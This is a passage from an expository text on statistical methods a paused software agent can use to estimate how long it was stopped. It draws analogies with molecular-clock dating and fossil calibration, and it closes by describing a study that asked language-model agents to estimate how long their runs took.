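If the pages were independent Poisson sources, the total number of changes in t days would have a mean and variance of 100t. The template updates raise the variance but leave the mean at 100t. The separate edits contribute 70t to the variance. Template updates happen three times a day across the ten sites, and each adds ten changes to the total, so they contribute 10² × 3t = 300t. The variance is therefore 370t, 3.7 times the Poisson value.

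The general formula uses the correlation, ρ (rho), between the change counts of two pages in the same cluster. Here ρ is 0.3, the share of each page's changes that come from the template. For n sources in clusters of m, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the effective number of sources is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 100 pages give about as much information as 100/3.7, or 27, independent pages. Survey statisticians use the same correction, which they call the design effect, when they interview several people from each household or school. The table gives the effective number of independent sources for 100 sources.

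| Sources per cluster | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 (exact copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 50 |
| 10 | 53 | 27 | 10 |
| 50 | 17 | 6 | 2 |

More pages from the same sites would hardly help. With ten sites and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, even if the agent tracks a thousand pages on each site. Adding ten pages from each of ten new sites would double the effective number from 27 to 54.

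For changed-or-not records, the correlation is somewhat lower, because an edited page looks the same to the agent whether or not its template also changed. If a share h of each page's changes comes from the template, the correlation is (e^(hλt) − 1)/(e^(λt) − 1). In the earlier example of 50 weekly pages, 20 of which had changed, the estimate of 3.5 days had a standard error of 0.8 days. If those pages came in clusters of ten with h = 0.3, the correlation would be 0.25 and the standard error would be 1.5 days.

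An agent with full histories can recover most of the loss by counting each template update once. The 100 pages then produce 70 separate edits and three template updates a day, or 73 independent events, so the effective number rises from 27 to 73. The agent must count the same way when it learns the rates, or its estimate of the pause will be 27 per cent too short.

### One factor for every source

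Now suppose that the sources copy nothing, but one unknown factor, R, multiplies all their rates of change during the pause. R averages 1 over many pauses, with a standard deviation of s. If R is 0.8, every source changes 20 per cent more slowly than usual.

For a given R, the number of changes follows a Poisson distribution with mean RΛt. Chance variation around that mean contributes Λt to the variance, on average. The mean also differs from one pause to another, which contributes s²(Λt)². Dividing the sum by (Λt)² gives the relative variance of the pooled estimate, N/Λ:

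1/(Λt) + s²

Extra sources increase Λ, which reduces the first term but doesn't change the second. With 10,000 expected changes and s = 0.2, the relative variance is 0.0001 + 0.04, so the error is its square root, about 20 per cent. Without the shared factor, the error would be 1 per cent.

| Changes expected | Error with no shared factor | Error if s = 0.05 | Error if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
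| 10 | 32% | 32% | 37% |
| 100 | 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5.1% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 20% |

The two terms are equal when the agent expects 1/s² changes, which is only 25 changes if s is 0.2. A pool with 40 changes a day reaches that number in 15 hours. With two edits a second, the invented wiki seemed to be enough to time a 2.5-day pause to within five minutes, but a shared factor with s = 0.05 would increase the error to three hours.

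Geneticists find the same pattern when they measure how active a gene is by counting fragments of its RNA. *voom*, a paper on analyzing these counts, gives the squared relative error as roughly 1/λ + φ, where λ is the expected count and φ (phi) measures biological variation. The error keeps falling as counts rise when laboratories repeat the measurement on the same material, but it levels off when they use different mice, even genetically identical ones, because the gene's activity differs from mouse to mouse.

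The agent can estimate s the same way as the dispersion, from counts of changes in past stretches about as long as the pause might be. For Poisson sources with a shared factor, the variance of these counts is the mean plus s² times the square of the mean. Suppose 50 past weeks averaged 280 changes with a standard deviation of 58. The variance is 3,364, so s² is (3,364 − 280)/280², or 0.039, and s is about 0.2. Bursts in individual sources also raise the variance, but only in proportion to the mean, so with thousands of changes per stretch they add much less than the shared factor does.

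The length of the stretches matters because a short disturbance averages out over a long pause. If every day had its own independent factor with a standard deviation of 0.2, s would be 0.2 for a one-day pause but 0.2/√21, or about 0.04, for a three-week one. But a slowdown that lasts all summer doesn't average out over a three-week pause.

### Dating species by their genes

In the early 1960s Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling proposed estimating how long ago two species diverged from the number of differences between their proteins. *The Genome as an Evolutionary Timepiece* describes their calculation for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. They calculated a rate of change from the differences between humans and horses, whose lineages split roughly 100 to 160 million years ago. Assuming this rate had stayed constant, they used it to date the split between humans and gorillas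 and the origins of several haemoglobin genes. The uncertainty in the date of the human-horse split alone makes the highest estimate for each of these events 1.6 times the lowest.

Motoo Kimura's neutral theory later gave a reason for a constant rate. *The Evolution of Molecular Clocks* explains that, under this theory, most genetic variation makes no difference to survival, so changes can accumulate at a nearly steady pace. In the simplest version, substitutions (changes to single units of the sequence) approximately follow a Poisson process. *A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for the molecular clock* notes that the numbers of substitutions in different lineages over the same time should then have a variance equal to their mean.

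Both lineages change after a split, so the expected difference between two species is 2 × rate × time. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 1.3 per cent. A rate of one substitution per site every billion years puts the split 6.5 million years ago. Twice that rate puts it 3.25 million years ago, which fits the sequences equally well.

Rates of molecular evolution vary. *Universal Pacemaker of Genome Evolution* (Snir, Wolf and Koonin, 2012) reports that the variation between lineages usually far exceeds what a Poisson process would produce. In one whole-genome comparison, rodents accumulated mutations about twice as fast as primates.

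Snir and colleagues propose that all the genes in a lineage speed up or slow down together, so their rates relative to each other stay nearly the same. They call this a universal pacemaker, the biological counterpart of a shared rate factor. They tested it on 2,294 gene trees from 100 species of bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. (A gene tree shows how one gene diverged across species, with branch lengths showing how much it changed.) The pacemaker fitted 73 per cent of the trees better than a constant clock did, and it did better overall in all 1,000 random resamplings of the trees. But the improvement was small. Branch lengths typically differed from their predicted values by a factor of 2.45 under the pacemaker and 2.48 under the clock, so most of the scatter in these data had causes other than a shared change of pace.

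Duchêne, Duchêne and colleagues (2024), in *ClockstaRX*, divide the variation more finely by separating lineage effects from gene effects. Lineage effects, such as a shorter time between generations, change the pace of the whole genome, as a holiday changes the pace of the agent's sources together. Gene effects make some genes faster than others in every lineage, like the ordinary differences in λ between sources. A third kind of effect occurs when some genes change pace in only some lineages, as when a release makes one repository unusually busy. Duchêne and colleagues write that real data frequently support a universal pacemaker.

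### The error that unlimited data leave

Ziheng Yang and Bruce Rannala showed in 2006 that even with unlimited sequence data, the uncertainty about dates would shrink only to a limit above zero, which depends on the fossil evidence used to calibrate the clock. In 2007 they extended the result to lineages whose rates change.

*Characterization of the Uncertainty of Divergence Time Estimation* (Zhu, Dos Reis and Yang, 2014) illustrates the limit with two simulated species that split 100 million years ago. The analysis started with a fossil date and an average substitution rate, each with a standard error of 10 per cent. Unlimited sequence data would reveal the exact product of rate and time. Dividing that product by the rate gives a date with a 10 per cent error, independent of the fossil date. Averaging the two dates reduces the error by a factor of √2, to 7 per cent, and more sequence data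 cannot reduce it further.

The simulations agreed with this reasoning. With unlimited data, the 95 per cent interval ran from 87.1 to 114.8 million years.

| Simulated data | Width of the 95% interval, in million years |
|---|---|
| No genes, fossils only | 39.2 |
| 1 gene of 1,000 sites | 32.3 |
| 1 gene of unlimited length | 30.2 |
| 10 genes of 1,000 sites | 28.6 |
| 100 genes of 1,000 sites | 27.9 |
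| Unlimited genes | 27.8 |

A single gene of unlimited length gives a worse date estimate than ten short ones because each gene can speed up or slow down on its own, and a longer sequence doesn't average that out. Zhu and colleagues therefore divide the variance of a date into three parts. One shrinks as the total amount of sequence grows, one shrinks only as the number of genes grows, and one comes from the calibration and remains.

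The same division works for the agent's estimate. Suppose its sources come in k equally busy groups, such as separate websites. Each group has its own independent rate factor with a standard deviation of g, on top of the factor s that all of them share. The relative variance is then approximately

1/(Λt) + g²/k + s²

With 10,000 expected changes, g = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the error is 36 per cent for one group, 22 per cent for ten groups and just over 20 per cent for 100.

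Zhu and colleagues found the advantage of separate groups in real data too. They dated five splits among six primate species from 7,947 genes. Joining all the genes and analysing them as one gave wider intervals for all five dates than analysing ten randomly chosen genes separately. For the oldest split, the joined genes gave 48.5 to 88.1 million years, and the ten separate genes, about 0.13 per cent of the data, gave 52.7 to 81.5. With 500 separate genes, the interval narrowed to 60.1 to 69.6.

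At the limit, the width of the interval grows in proportion to the age of the split. *Using Phylogenomic Data to Explore the Effects of Relaxed Clocks* expresses the remaining uncertainty as an amount per million years of divergence. For an agent whose sources share a factor with s = 0.2, this means an error of 12 minutes for every hour of the pause, as long as s stays the same. Biologists can already come close to the limit with finite data. *The Limits of Bayesian Estimates of Divergence Times in Measurably Evolving Populations* reports that, in simulations calibrated by genomes of known age, estimates come close at around 95,000 distinct site patterns, the different combinations of DNA letters found at one position across the genomes.

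### How more genes can make a date worse

An analysis that treats shared errors as independent can give a narrow interval around a wrong date. In *The Impact of the Rate Prior on Bayesian Estimation of Divergence Times*, dos Reis, Zhu and Yang (2014) found this fault in widely used dating programs. These programs start from a prior for each gene's rate, which is a probability distribution for the rate before accounting for the data.

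The experiment's prior for each gene's rate was wide, with a standard deviation of 71 per cent. But the programs treated the genes as independent, and the average of 300 independent rates has a standard deviation of only 71/√300, or 4 per cent. In effect, the programs treated the average rate as almost exactly known.

Dos Reis and colleagues then chose wrong values for the prior on the rate. With 300 genes and an assumed rate ten times too high, they estimated that humans and chimpanzees split 3.3 million years ago, with an interval of 2.9 to 3.6. With a rate ten times too low, the estimate was 26.4 million years, with an interval of 24.7 to 28.2. Fossils suggest 5.7 to 10 million years. With only one gene, both wrong priors gave dates within that range, so adding genes made the estimates worse.

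The solution was to set a prior on the average rate of all the genes, then divide the total rate among them at random. All three priors, including the two wrong ones, then gave an estimate of 6.0 million years, with an interval of 5.7 to 6.5 million.

An agent can make the same mistake. Errors in its rates partly cancel if they arise by chance from separate short logs, as in the repository example, but not if they share a cause, such as a crawler that missed half the changes on every page. An agent with 300 sources should therefore judge how uncertain their combined rate is, rather than calculate that uncertainty as if the 300 errors were independent.

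Conflicting evidence can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Rannala warns in *Species Divergence Time Inference*, an overview of his work, that when fossil dates disagree with the relative branch lengths in a tree, an estimate can be grossly incorrect and still have a narrow interval. He recommends checking overly narrow intervals carefully.

### Where web pages differ from genes

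The same mathematics applies to both problems because in each we can observe only the product of rate and time, and a common factor can affect many sources at once. One of the agent's advantages over the biologist is that it can measure its sources' rates directly, by watching them for a known number of days before the pause. Biologists can't watch primate genes change over 60 million years, so they have to calibrate their clocks with fossils or with old DNA of known age.

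The agent also has more choice of sources than a biologist does. Every gene in a lineage has passed through the same generations, so a biologist can't pick genes unaffected by a change in generation time. The agent can add pages from a country with different holidays, or files that a program updates on a schedule. If two equally busy groups of sources have independent factors, each with s = 0.2, pooling them lowers the limit from 20 to 14 per cent.

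Some shared factors also have known causes. If the agent learns that the code host was down for six hours, it can allow for those hours in the accumulated rate, as it does for nights. Only the part of the factor it can't predict counts towards s.

Biologists study many splits on one tree, and a reliable date for one helps to date the others. Dos Reis and colleagues found that with 26 fossil calibrations on a tree of 36 mammals, the choice of prior made little difference to the dates. But a paused agent has only one unknown interval. It could use earlier pauses whose length it later learned as calibrations, but only if its sources behave the same way this time.

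### Grouping sources by origin

To count copied changes only once, the agent has to know which sources share an origin. Good evidence of this includes a common owner, template or bot account, and identical edits that appear in several places within minutes.

When the agent can't see a link between sources, it can look for ones that have sped up and slowed down together in the past. Duchêne and colleagues do this for genes with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the joint variation. Their software then shuffles the data many times to check whether each pattern is stronger than expected by chance. If one pattern is enough, they recommend a single clock for all genes, with a different relative rate for each.

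Sorting sources into separate groups is harder. *On the number of genomic pacemakers* (Snir, 2014) allows for several pacemakers, each governing its own set of genes, and offers a procedure for finding the sets. But when Duchêne and colleagues simulated data with a known number of groups, their software generally had difficulty recovering that number. An agent with a few months of counts would probably have similar trouble, so grouping sources by known owner is safer.

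### A random factor in the likelihood

Grouping can't remove a factor that affects every source, but the agent can include the factor in its likelihood if it has enough history to estimate s. *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods* (Varin, Reid and Firth, 2011) describes a common model of this kind, in which a random factor with a mean of 1 multiplies the rate of a Poisson count. If the factor follows a gamma distribution, the count follows a negative binomial distribution, which is wider than a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

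The earlier count of 100 changes at 40 a day gave a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.0 days. With a gamma factor and s = 0.2, the estimate is still 2.5 days, but the interval becomes 1.7 to 4.0 days. Counting 10,000 changes from sources that make 4,000 a day would narrow it only slightly, to 1.7 to 3.9 days.

Using a single factor for the whole pause is a simplification. Varin and colleagues describe an extension that gives each period its own factor and makes neighbouring periods more alike than distant ones. It was first used in a clinical trial that counted the painkiller doses patients took in successive periods after abdominal surgery. An agent could use it to model a busy season that fades over several weeks, but would need to estimate both s and how quickly the similarity declines as periods get further apart.

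### Resampling whole clusters

If the agent knows the clusters but not the correlations within them, it can estimate its error from the differences between clusters. The jackknife, which Varin and colleagues cover, leaves out one cluster at a time and recalculates the estimate.

Suppose five websites each make eight changes a day, and the agent counts 10, 15, 18, 22 and 35 changes on them. The total of 100, at 40 a day, again gives 2.5 days. Without the quietest site, the total is 90 at 32 a day, which gives 2.8 days.

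| Changes on the omitted site | Estimate from the other four |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.81 days |
| 15 | 2.66 days |
| 18 | 2.56 days |
| 22 | 2.44 days |
| 35 | 2.03 days |

The jackknife adds up the squared differences between these estimates and 2.5, multiplies the sum by 4/5, which is (n − 1)/n for n = 5 clusters, and takes the square root. This gives a standard error of 0.53 days, or about 13 hours, compared with six hours from the Poisson formula. The bootstrap also estimates the uncertainty, by drawing whole clusters at random, with repeats, and recalculating the estimate hundreds of times. Drawing individual pages instead would break up the clusters and hide the correlation.

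Both methods need a fair number of independent clusters, and five are too few to calculate the error reliably. They also miss any factor that all the clusters share. If a holiday halved the changes on all five sites, every estimate in the table would fall by half, and so would the calculated error.

### Composite likelihood

The exact likelihood for linked sources can be hard to calculate. For ten linked pages with changed-or-not records, it requires a probability for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. Composite likelihood avoids this by multiplying the separate probabilities as if the sources were independent. The agent then finds the peak as usual and corrects the error. *Assessing the Impact of Block Size on Block Likelihood Estimation* (2024) describes the approach as a misspecified likelihood, meaning one based on a false assumption, in this case independence.

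The correction compares two quantities, H and J. H is the average curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, which measures how precise the estimate appears to be. J is the actual variance of the log-likelihood's slope at the true value of t. If the sources are independent, H and J are equal and the variance of the estimate is 1/H. Otherwise, for a single unknown such as t, the variance is J/H². Varin and colleagues call its inverse, H²/J, the Godambe information.

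For pooled counts, the slope is N/t − Λ. This makes H equal to Λ/t and J equal to the variance of N divided by t², so the corrected variance is

J/H² = (variance of N) / Λ²

With independent Poisson sources, the variance of N is Λt and the formula gives t/Λ, as before. For the 100 pages on ten sites, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so the typical error for a 2.5-day pause rises from 3.8 to 7.3 hours. The estimate is still N/Λ, because links between sources make its errors larger but don't change its average.

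J is hard to estimate because the agent can't measure a variance from one total. Varin and colleagues explain that the analyst needs nearly independent replicates within the data, or otherwise has to fall back on a model. The agent can use separate clusters as replicates, but this method, like the jackknife, misses any factor that affects all the clusters together. Past periods about as long as the pause capture such factors better, because their counts also vary with holidays and outages, provided the history is long enough to include some.

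## Fossil dates, and why a minimum is easier to establish than a maximum

A shared rate factor can make the estimated pause too long or too short. Other faults bias the estimate in only one direction. For example, an agent that unknowingly reads old copies of its pages misses changes and underestimates the pause. Its minimum for the pause may still be sound, but its maximum will be too low. Palaeontologists have a similar problem with the ages of species.

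### How fossils limit a date

A fossil shows that its lineage existed when the rock around it formed, so the lineage is at least as old as the rock. The absence of older fossils is much weaker evidence that the lineage is no older. According to *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* (2019), a group starts as a single lineage, probably in a small area, with few features that would identify its fossils. Rocks of the right age and kind may also be missing. A palaeontologist knows when an interval ended and wants to know when it began. The agent has the reverse problem, so the latest visible change corresponds to the oldest fossil.

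Benton and Donoghue (2007), in *Paleontological Evidence to Date the Tree of Life*, argued that fossils give good minimum ages but poorer maximum ages. The split between the ancestors of mammals and those of birds is a standard example. Early members of both lines occur in one rock formation, which Benton, Donoghue and Asher (2009), in *Calibrating and constraining molecular clocks*, date to between 314.5 and 313.4 million years ago, give or take 1.1 million. Their minimum is the youngest possible age, 312.3 million years. The maximum is far less certain because few sites might have yielded older relatives.

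Benton and colleagues recommend a "hard" minimum, which rules out any younger date, and a "soft" maximum, which makes older dates increasingly improbable without excluding them. Ziheng Yang and Bruce Rannala had introduced soft bounds to the statistics of species dating in 2006. *Species Divergence Time Inference* explains that soft bounds, unlike hard ones, let the sequence data correct a poor fossil date.

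Some analysts allow a small chance of error on the minimum as well as the maximum. Barba-Montoya, dos Reis and Yang (2017), in *Comparison of different strategies for using fossil calibrations*, gave the minimum a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the maximum a 5 per cent chance in one dating program, while two other programs treated both as hard limits. *The Making of Calibration Sausage* objects to software settings that routinely allow a 5 per cent chance of error on the minimum, because a group cannot be younger than its oldest fossil. That is true if the fossil belongs to the group and is correctly dated, but a soft minimum is reasonable when either is in doubt.

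### Coins and news reports

Archaeologists use coins to set the same kind of limit. If a sealed grave contains coins struck in 1588 and 1595, someone closed it in 1595 or later, and the older coin doesn't change that limit. The coins don't establish a latest date for the burial, since coins can stay in use for generations.

A page that reports a dated event can serve the same purpose for an agent as the coin. If the agent took its snapshots on 3 March and, on resuming, finds a report of a match played on 20 March, the pause lasted at least 17 days. A page that only announces the match doesn't establish this minimum, because someone could have written it weeks in advance.

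Like the date of a last edit, the report gives a minimum length for the pause regardless of how often the page changes, as long as the agent can trust the dates. But if the page mentions nothing after 20 March, the agent can't conclude that it resumed soon afterwards, because the page's editors may have lost interest or the agent may be reading an old copy.

### Changes that the agent doesn't see

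Unlike fossils, counts of changes make a maximum as easy to establish as a minimum, if the agent can trust its rates and see every change. The earlier count of 100 changes at 40 a day gave an interval of 2.0 to 3.0 days, with a 2.5 per cent error allowed at each end. The limits below are calculated separately. A 95 per cent minimum is longer than the true pause at most 5 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent maximum is shorter than the true pause at most 5 per cent of the time. For the same count, these limits are 2.1 and 3.0 days.

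The asymmetry appears when some changes are hidden. Suppose each change has a probability p of being visible to the agent, independently of the others. The visible changes still follow a Poisson process, but at a rate of pΛ instead of Λ. A count of 100 is compatible with an expected number between 84.1 and 118.1, so the limits become

minimum = 84.1 / (pΛ), maximum = 118.1 / (pΛ)

| Share of changes visible (p) | 95% minimum | 95% maximum |
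|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 days | 3.0 days |
| 50% | 4.2 days | 5.9 days |
| 25% | 8.4 days | 11.8 days |
| 10% | 21 days | 30 days |

If the agent knows p, it can use the matching row, where the ratio of the maximum to the minimum is the same as before. If it doesn't know p, it needs limits that hold for every row. The minimum of 2.1 days holds for every row, because p can't be more than 1 and a smaller p only implies a longer pause, but no maximum does, because 3.0/p grows without limit as p approaches zero.

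*Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* describes a similar effect in a thought experiment about the order of birds that includes nightjars. If fossils formed and survived at a constant rate, the order's maximum age would be about 70 million years. If birds already existed in the Cretaceous period but left fossils at only a tenth of the later rate, the maximum would rise to about 90 million years.

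Hidden changes do no harm if the log from which the agent learned its rates missed the same share of them. The trouble comes when the agent sees a smaller share after the pause than it did before. There are three common causes:

- **Cached copies.** A server or the agent's own software may return a stored copy of a page instead of the current one, and the copy lacks every change since someone stored it.
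- **Dead sources.** A site's owner may abandon it, or a project may move to another repository and leave the old one in place.
- **Merged changes.** Programmers sometimes combine ten commits into one before adding them to the main version, and the history then shows a single change.

Unlike the other two, cached copies hide the last part of the pause rather than a random share of the changes. Suppose the pause lasts 2.5 days but every copy is a day old. At 40 changes a day, the agent finds about 60 changes instead of 100. It estimates 1.5 days, with a minimum of 1.2 and a maximum of 1.9. The minimum is correct, but the maximum is less than the true length. The agent can set a valid maximum only if it knows a limit on the age of the copies. If it knows that no copy is more than a day old, for example, it can add a day to the maximum, which gives 2.9 days.

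### When every page has changed

An agent that records only whether each source has changed may be unable to set a maximum on the length of its pause, even if it detects every source that changed. This happens at saturation, when nearly every source has changed at least once. Suppose an agent tracks 50 pages that each change once a week on average, and all 50 have changed. If the pages change independently, the probability of this after a pause of t weeks is (1 − e^(−λt))^50, where λ is one change per week.

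| Length of pause | Probability that all 50 pages have changed |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.07% |
| 3 weeks | 8% |
| 4 weeks | 40% |
| 6 weeks | 88% |
| 10 weeks | 99.8% |
| 1 year | practically 100% |

The 95 per cent minimum is the length at which the probability reaches 5 per cent. For n pages, setting (1 − e^(−λt))^n equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = −ln(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / λ

With n = 50, this is 2.84 weeks, or about 20 days. As in the earlier examples where every page had changed, there is no finite maximum, because a pause of ten years would produce the same record as a pause of ten weeks.

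More pages of the same kind raise the minimum slowly and still give no maximum. If 500 weekly pages had all changed, the minimum would be 36 days, and each tenfold increase in the number of pages would add about 16 days.

To get a maximum, the agent needs slower pages that haven't changed. Suppose it also tracks 18 pages that each change once a year on average, and finds all of them unchanged. Together they average 18 changes a year, so the probability of no change falls to 5 per cent after 3.0/18 of a year, or about two months. If the slow pages are still in use, the pause lasted between 20 days and two months.

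Abandoned pages can also hide saturation. If two of the 50 weekly pages are abandoned, only 48 will have changed after a ten-week pause. An agent that treats the abandoned two as live calculates a 95 per cent maximum of 4.9 weeks, about half the true length. It can't use the other 48 pages to correct the error, because they would very probably all have changed after either five weeks or ten.

### When nothing has changed

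A record with no changes seems to give a maximum for the length of the pause but no minimum. If changes occur at a combined rate of Λ, the probability of seeing none during a pause of length t is e^(−Λt), which falls to 5 per cent when Λt is 3.0. At 40 changes a day, this gives a t of 0.075 days, so the 95 per cent maximum is about 1.8 hours.

This limit is only as good as the agent's grounds for believing that the sources are live. Let w be the probability that everything the agent reads comes from a store filled before the pause. The probability of finding no change is then

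w + (1 − w)e^(−Λt)

The probability of finding no change can't fall below w, however long the pause. The 95 per cent maximum rises from 1.8 hours to only 1.9 if w is 1 per cent, and to 2.7 if w is 4 per cent. If w is 5 per cent or more, there is no 95 per cent maximum, because even an agent paused for a year would find no change at least one time in 20.

Even a small w matters if long pauses are common. Suppose operators pause the agent for an hour as often as for a day. If the sources are certain to be live, finding no change practically rules out a day-long pause. If w is 1 per cent, the probability of a day-long pause is about 5 per cent, because sources that show no change after a day are far more likely to be stale copies than live sources that happened not to change.

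### How a minimum can fail

Hidden changes don't invalidate the minimum, because they only lower the count. Anything that raises the count, such as a false alarm, can make the minimum too high. Suppose a page changes once a year on average and now appears to have changed. That page alone gives a 95 per cent minimum of 19 days, because in a shorter pause it would change less than 5 per cent of the time. If the probability of a false alarm is 1 per cent, the minimum falls to 15 days. If it is 5 per cent or more, there is no minimum, just as unchanged sources give no maximum once w reaches 5 per cent.

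A busy period, in which the shared rate factor R exceeds 1, can also break the minimum. The expected number of visible changes is then

pRΛt

Unlike the visible share p, R can exceed 1. If the rate doubles in the week before a software release, the agent may count 100 changes after only 1.25 days, making its minimum of 2.1 days wrong. Bursts in a single source can also push the count too high. The minimum is therefore safer than the maximum only to the extent that hidden changes are a bigger problem than extra ones. For an agent that reads full histories directly from a server, extra changes may be the bigger problem, which would make the maximum safer.

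A fossil dated too old can give a false minimum age. In 1996 researchers reported fossils of *Phosphatherium*, an early relative of elephants, from Moroccan rocks that they took to be about 60 million years old. Later work showed that the rocks were 5 to 7 million years younger. Benton and colleagues describe how researchers studying rodent evolution had meanwhile used the wrong date as one of seven minimum ages. When those researchers tested each date alone, only the *Phosphatherium* date failed to predict any of the other six within its 95 per cent interval. The agent could likewise get a false minimum from an event dated too late, for example because of a mistyped month on a page or a server clock that runs fast.

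A soft minimum, which allows some chance that the date is wrong, limits the error a bad date can cause. Suppose a mistyped date implies a pause of at least five days, while 100 changes at 40 a day give an estimate of 2.5 days. If the agent treats the date as certain, it must answer five days or more, even though a pause that long makes the count at least 20 trillion times less probable than a 2.5-day pause would. If it allows a 1 per cent chance that the date is wrong, the estimate stays near 2.5 days. This assumes that the agent trusts its rates and can see nearly all the changes. If p, the share of changes it can see, might be a half, 100 visible changes fit a five-day pause well, and the agent has no reason to reject the date.

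### The largest of many minima

If several minimums are all correct, the largest is the most informative, like the latest coin in a grave. But if each minimum could be wrong, the largest is also the most likely to be wrong.

This can happen with counts, as in the earlier pool of 40 reference files, which each change about once in ten days. After a pause of 2.5 days, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one file has changed twice or more. Taken alone, such a file gives a 95 per cent minimum of 3.6 days or higher, which is longer than the actual pause. Each file's minimum is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time, but the highest of 40 minimums is wrong much more often. The agent should instead calculate one minimum from the pooled count.

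Dated events can't be pooled in this way, but the agent can require several of them to support the same minimum. Suppose it has 50 dated pages, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying a date later than the restart. The largest minimum pause implied by these dates is wrong if any page has such a date. The second largest is wrong only if at least two pages do, and the third largest only if at least three do.

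| Minimum used | Chance that it is too high |
|---|---|
| Largest of 50 | 39% |
| Second largest | 9% |
| Third largest | 1.4% |

Using the third-latest date instead of the latest usually makes little difference. If many pages report fresh events every day, the two dates will be close together. The gap is larger if only one page has recent news.

Agreement helps only if the pages' errors are independent. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report with the same wrong date count as one source. Benton and colleagues similarly warn that fossil dates that agree may be right, or may all be affected by the same fault. Disagreement doesn't prove that a date is wrong, either. They cite a case in which two dates could both be correct but seemed to conflict because the model of evolutionary rates was wrong.

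An agent that takes the smallest of many maxima runs the same risk, because a single dead page can then set the limit.

### What would secure a maximum

Palaeontologists sometimes set a maximum by convention. *Multi-gene phylogeny and divergence estimations for Evaniidae (Hymenoptera)*, a study of wasps, puts the 95 per cent range for each group's origin at 2 to 25 million years before its oldest fossil, and calls the 25-million-year limit arbitrary. An agent could likewise assume that no pause exceeds a month, but it would not have derived that maximum from the sources.

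A better method uses the spacing of the fossils. If n finds are scattered at random over a lineage's whole history, the chance that all of them fall within the most recent part, of length s, is (s/t)^n, where t is the lineage's true age. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a maximum of

t = s × 0.05^(−1/n)

where s is the age of the oldest find. The agent can apply the formula to dated changes, with s as the time from the snapshot to the latest change. In the first example, a page had five changes, the last of them 2.2 days after the snapshot. The formula gives a maximum of 4.0 days, compared with 3.7 days from the known rate of two changes a day. With 100 changes, the maximum is only 3 per cent longer than s.

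The formula contains neither the change rate nor p, so hidden changes don't invalidate this maximum as long as they are missing at random throughout the pause. Cached copies violate that condition because they hide the end of the pause, and the fossil record can violate it too. *Using the Fossil Record to Evaluate Timetree Timescales* applies the formula to *Mellita*, a genus of sand dollars known from at least ten sites on the Atlantic coast of the United States. The oldest fossils there are about 4 million years old, and the formula gives a maximum of about 5 million. But *Mellita* lives only on sand, and one of the older rock formations is mud. Allowing for the mud and for gaps in the rock doubles the maximum to about 10 million years.

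The usual remedy is to use a control group of other organisms that fossilize in the same conditions. If they occur in older rocks and the group being dated doesn't, its absence is more likely to be real. *A Cambrian–Ordovician Terrestrialization of Arachnids* uses this method to set a soft maximum of 559 million years for the split between arthropods and velvet worms. Rocks of about that age preserve other animals' tracks and could have preserved arthropod tracks, but contain none. The earliest known arthropod tracks set the minimum at 528.8 million years. *Integrated phylogenomics and fossil data illuminate the evolution of beetles* requires more than one such absence, and relies on a series of well-studied deposits between the minimum and the maximum.

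For the agent, a control is a fast-changing source that it reads by the same route as the slow ones. If a page that normally changes every minute hasn't changed since the snapshot, the agent should suspect a cached copy and give no weight to the unchanged slow pages either. If the fast page has changed, its copy is newer than the snapshot but could still be days old, so the agent can watch it for a few more minutes. A live page that changes once a minute on average will change again within three minutes 95 per cent of the time. This test only checks whether the route delivers current copies, and a slow page read by that route may still have been abandoned.

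A measured lower limit on p also gives a maximum for the pause. Suppose that after earlier pauses the agent saw 90 of 100 changes that full histories later confirmed. With 95 per cent confidence, p is at least 84 per cent, so 100 changes at 40 a day give a maximum of about 3.5 days instead of 3.0. The limit on p and the limit on the number of changes each have up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the maximum has up to a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, or more if the agent now sees a smaller share of changes than it did after those earlier pauses.

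The most reliable maximum comes from something that must happen by a known time. If a server ends every login session after 12 hours and the agent's session still works, the pause lasted less than 12 hours. A source that changes on a strict schedule gives the same kind of limit, as the example of three daily updates showed. Both limits rely on a rule instead of an average rate, so they are wrong only if someone has changed the rule or the program that enforces it has stopped.

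## Tests of language-model agents asked how much time has passed

The methods so far assume that an agent compares its sources carefully and gets the arithmetic right. Researchers have tested how real agents handle time, but they have mostly asked about something other than the length of a pause. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes, its operators stop it for three days, and it then works for another ten minutes. Its runtime is 30 minutes. A share price it read before the pause is stale, but a city's population figure probably isn't. To know today's date, it also needs to know the date it started. An agent can be right about any one of its runtime, the length of its pause, which information is stale, and today's date, and still be wrong about the others.

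### How long a finished run took

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they had just worked. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it.

Each agent first completed 23 tasks with no time limit. Ten required reproducing the results of published research, ten were hard multiple-choice science questions, and three involved command-line work. The experimenters then asked the agent how many minutes each run had taken, twice in each of five conditions.

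| Condition | What the agent had when it answered |
|---|---|
| Oracle | The finished session, its usual tools and a tool that gives the elapsed time |
| Native | The finished session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | The finished session, with every tool turned off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log, with no tools |
| Scrubbed | A rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other explicit time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning |

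Error is the factor by which an estimate is too long or too short, averaged as a geometric mean. For a ten-minute run, estimates of five minutes and 20 minutes are both off by a factor of two.

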